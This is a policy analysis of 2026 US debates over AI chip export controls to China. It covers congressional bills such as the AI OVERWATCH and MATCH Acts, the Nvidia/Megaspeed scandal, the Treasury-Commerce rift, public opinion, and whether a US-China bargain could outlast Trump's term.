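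### What a president can do alone

Trump needed nobody's permission to hold summits with Xi, adopt the phrase "strategic stability" or announce an incident channel. The 2018 export control law leaves most licensing decisions to the executive, so he could allow H200 sales to China through a BIS rule change. He can also withhold weapons from Taiwan, because Congress can vote to block an arms sale but cannot easily force a president to make one. In May 2026 he called a pending $14 billion arms package a "very good negotiating chip with China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. A month later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted that the sales were not up for negotiation.

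Congress has more control over lasting policy. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and a statute can take away a president's discretion over exports. Committees can demand records and witnesses.

Congress could also strengthen the incident channel by requiring companies to report AI accidents. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

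### The export-control bills

The House Foreign Affairs Committee began moving against the H200 decision within weeks. In January 2026 it voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a chip licensing bill by its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). The bill would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips, somewhat as it has over arms sales.

In March the committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote. A week earlier prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

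On 22 April the committee approved a larger package, which Lokmat Times' *US House panel clears 20 measures to curb China's chip ambitions* (2026) put at 20 measures. Its centrepiece, the MATCH Act, deals with the machines that make chips. It would ban sales to China of deep ultraviolet lithography systems, which print circuits on silicon, and of advanced etching tools. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains two further changes:

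- Existing controls focus on individual factories, so a Chinese company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. The bill would cover companies and their affiliates.
- Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. If they did not, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology.

The MATCH Act could damage relations with Beijing more than a ban on the H200 would. Chinese officials have themselves kept most H200s out of the mainland, but their plan for self-sufficiency depends on foreign machines. Three days after the vote, China's Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute and necessary measures" if the bills became law, according to People's Daily Online's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026).

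The smaller April bills would strengthen BIS itself, for example by posting more export control officers abroad and extending the time limit for prosecuting violations (Govly, *Markup on Various Measures*, 2026). Representative Michael McCaul also promoted a bill to write a "presumption of denial" for sensitive technology into law (McCaul's office, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). That could stop a president from dropping the presumption, as Trump's BIS did for the H200 in January.

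| Bill | Main effect | Status on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Gives Congress more control over advanced chip exports | House committee approved it in January; in the Senate's defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes chipmakers do more to prevent smuggling, including location checks | House committee approved it in March; in the Senate's defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restricts chipmaking machines and presses allies to do the same | House committee approved it in April; in the Senate's defence bill |
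| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards people who report export violations | House committee approved it in April |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Authorises sanctions for stealing AI models | House committee approved it in April |

None of these bills had become law by 3 December, and negotiators were still revising the texts. Lau and colleagues report that a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting it access to them. Whether that would end H200 sales depends on which chips the final text covers.

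### Why the defence bill matters

Trump could veto any of these bills if Congress sent it to him on its own, so supporters want to include them in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

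Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. An override takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. In the new Congress, which meets on 3 January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need the votes of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The January committee vote suggests that many Republicans support chip controls, but voting to override a president's veto is harder than voting in committee.

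The White House opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January but was negotiating over it by November. It had added provisions on overseas data centres and given technical comments on the MATCH Act, without endorsing either bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

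On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures proposed for the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His committee oversees export controls, so his opposition could have given negotiators a reason to drop the measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of them passing at up to 65 percent. That is an advocate's guess, but Scott's support makes it more plausible.

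### The coalitions

Hawks in both parties agree on the bills but describe the problem differently. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, presented the April package as support for Trump's "vision for American AI dominance" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, emphasises Nvidia's profits and its influence over the government. She sponsors the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act with the Republican Jim Banks.

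Populists on the right mostly side with the hawks. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has attacked Nvidia's sales to China, and Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2025 to cut most AI ties between the two countries. They distrust large technology companies as well as Beijing.

AI laboratories and chipmakers disagree over controls on chip sales to China. Anthropic has been the most prominent laboratory calling for tight controls, and groups such as Steinhauser's share its position. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, has warned that the security devices the Chip Security Act would require are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

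A former congressman made the industry's case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) by comparing chips to satellites. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He fears that chip buyers will also avoid American products, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

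European companies could already build good satellites in 1998, whereas no foreign company yet matches Nvidia's best chips, so the comparison is stronger for the long run than for the next few years. Huawei also grew while Washington was licensing the H200 and Beijing was limiting purchases, which suggests that American restrictions only partly explain its growth. But the example does show that a statutory limit can last a long time, since Congress did not restore the executive's discretion over satellites until the defence bill for 2013, about fourteen years later.

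Restrainers have little power in this debate. None of the main bills would loosen controls or commit Washington to parity, and only two members of Mast's committee voted against his bill. Scholars such as Lonergan and Jensen argue for a lighter policy, but the lobbying for it comes mostly from chip sellers. When those companies lose credibility, restrainers have no comparable group of legislators to rely on.

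### Treasury against Commerce

In November 2026 a disagreement within the administration became public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and officials at the State Department, the Pentagon and the office of the US Trade Representative were at odds with Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department over Megaspeed, which had bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. Officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting some of the chips to China. The company has said there is "no evidence" that it did.

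Bessent's side wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. An interagency committee decides on additions, but Commerce chairs it and issues the rules. Bessent told CNBC on 13 November that Commerce "has the pen" and had delayed for months, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, reported that he had already challenged Lutnick face to face, which Commerce denied. They also found that Commerce had added no company to the list for more than a year.

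Sources told Curi and Caputo that Lutnick feared a blacklisting would escalate the trade war. Trump gave the same explanation when he defended Lutnick, saying that without the delay "you could have a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. By this account, the United States was accommodating China by not enforcing its own rules. Washington can make such a concession without announcing it, but Beijing can't rely on it, because the policy can end when another department gets the president's attention.

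Trump's position is hard to establish. The Washington Post reported that he had asked Lutnick three times for more chip restrictions. Bessent said Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, but Trump had approved sales of the H200, the H100's successor. On 16 November Trump told reporters that he understood "very well both sides" and would decide.

By then, Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule on overseas data centres. Four days later, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). This position put him ahead of Lutnick but behind Congress, and it fits his other job as Trump's main negotiator with Beijing.

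### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearings

The New York Times reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Beijing rejects the claim. Huang acknowledged an affair with her but denied sharing confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but it turned a technical dispute about licences into a political scandal.

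Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back. After Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, the board had reinstated him by 23 November. Reports have therefore described him as both the chief executive and the former chief executive, but he held the post when he testified in December.

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and in late 2025 passed the case to the Justice Department, which is examining whether the company broke export law. The New York Times reported that the referral followed contact from Nvidia's lawyers. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and a person familiar with the case denied that Nvidia intervened, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, along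 with six other companies in Southeast Asia.

On 19 November, Mast used his powers under the 2018 law to publish the licensing records behind the H200 approvals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history and says that Nvidia proposed to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. No court has tested the committee's characterisation. Even so, future presidents who grant generous licences can now expect that a committee chairman from their own party may publish the records.

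On 1 December Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours from leaders of two House committees. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, without specifying that they were Nvidia's. Huang also testified that the White House had given him guidance on his testimony, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was due before the same committees the next day.

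Huang then testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Scott opened the hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lutnick has agreed to testify there on 10 December. Democrats have also asked whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions, and The New York Times found a dozen ties between the Trump family and the company, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*. Neither inquiry has established that money changed a licensing decision.

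The Megaspeed scandal sped up the bills but did not start them. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the chip measures were already heading for the defence bill in July. That was more than three months before the Megaspeed story broke.

### What voters want

The public is more open to cooperation with China than Congress is. In a July 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey of about 2,100 adults, 53 percent said the United States should respond to China's rise with friendly cooperation and engagement rather than work actively to limit its power, up from 40 percent a year earlier. In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 3,600 adults, 33 percent called China an enemy rather than a competitor or a partner, down from 42 percent in 2024.

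Gallup asked about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Nearly four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans apparently want the United States to lead in AI but would accept slower development to keep safety rules, which is roughly Amodei's position.

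These surveys predate the Megaspeed affair and did not ask about chip sales. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is poor evidence of their views on China, because many may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs. The polls suggest that a president could defend talks with Beijing to the public, but they do not show that voters would reward him for it.

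### Could a bargain outlast the two leaders?

Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi faces no term limit. American presidents have often abandoned agreements their predecessors made without Congress. Obama accepted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. Trump also dropped Biden's AI diffusion rule within four months of its publication.

As a president's term nears its end, Beijing becomes less willing to make concessions in return for American ones. Suppose China considers an irreversible step, such as letting inspectors see how its data centres work, which it regards as a loss of 6 units. In return, Washington relaxes controls, which benefits China by 2 units a year. With two years left in Trump's term, Beijing can count on 4 units. A successor who kept the policy for four years would add 8, so Beijing gains from the bargain only if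 it thinks the chance of that is above one quarter. With one year left, the chance would have to be above one half. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a late-term president can more easily get concessions that both sides could reverse.

A law or a treaty would reassure Beijing more, but there is little prospect of either. A treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate, and the bills now under discussion would restrict China. If a permanent chip ban passes, it will constrain Trump's chip policy as Jackson–Vanik constrained Nixon's trade policy, and a president who later wanted to offer China chips in return for safety commitments would first need Congress's approval.

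Some executive agreements have lasted, however. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement never went to the Senate, but it survived changes of president because both navies found it useful and neither had given up ships to get it. The AI incident channel could last for the same reason if technical staff on both sides start using it before 2029. Democrats have less reason to close it than to stop H200 sales, since Biden agreed to the Lima sentence with Xi while tightening chip controls.
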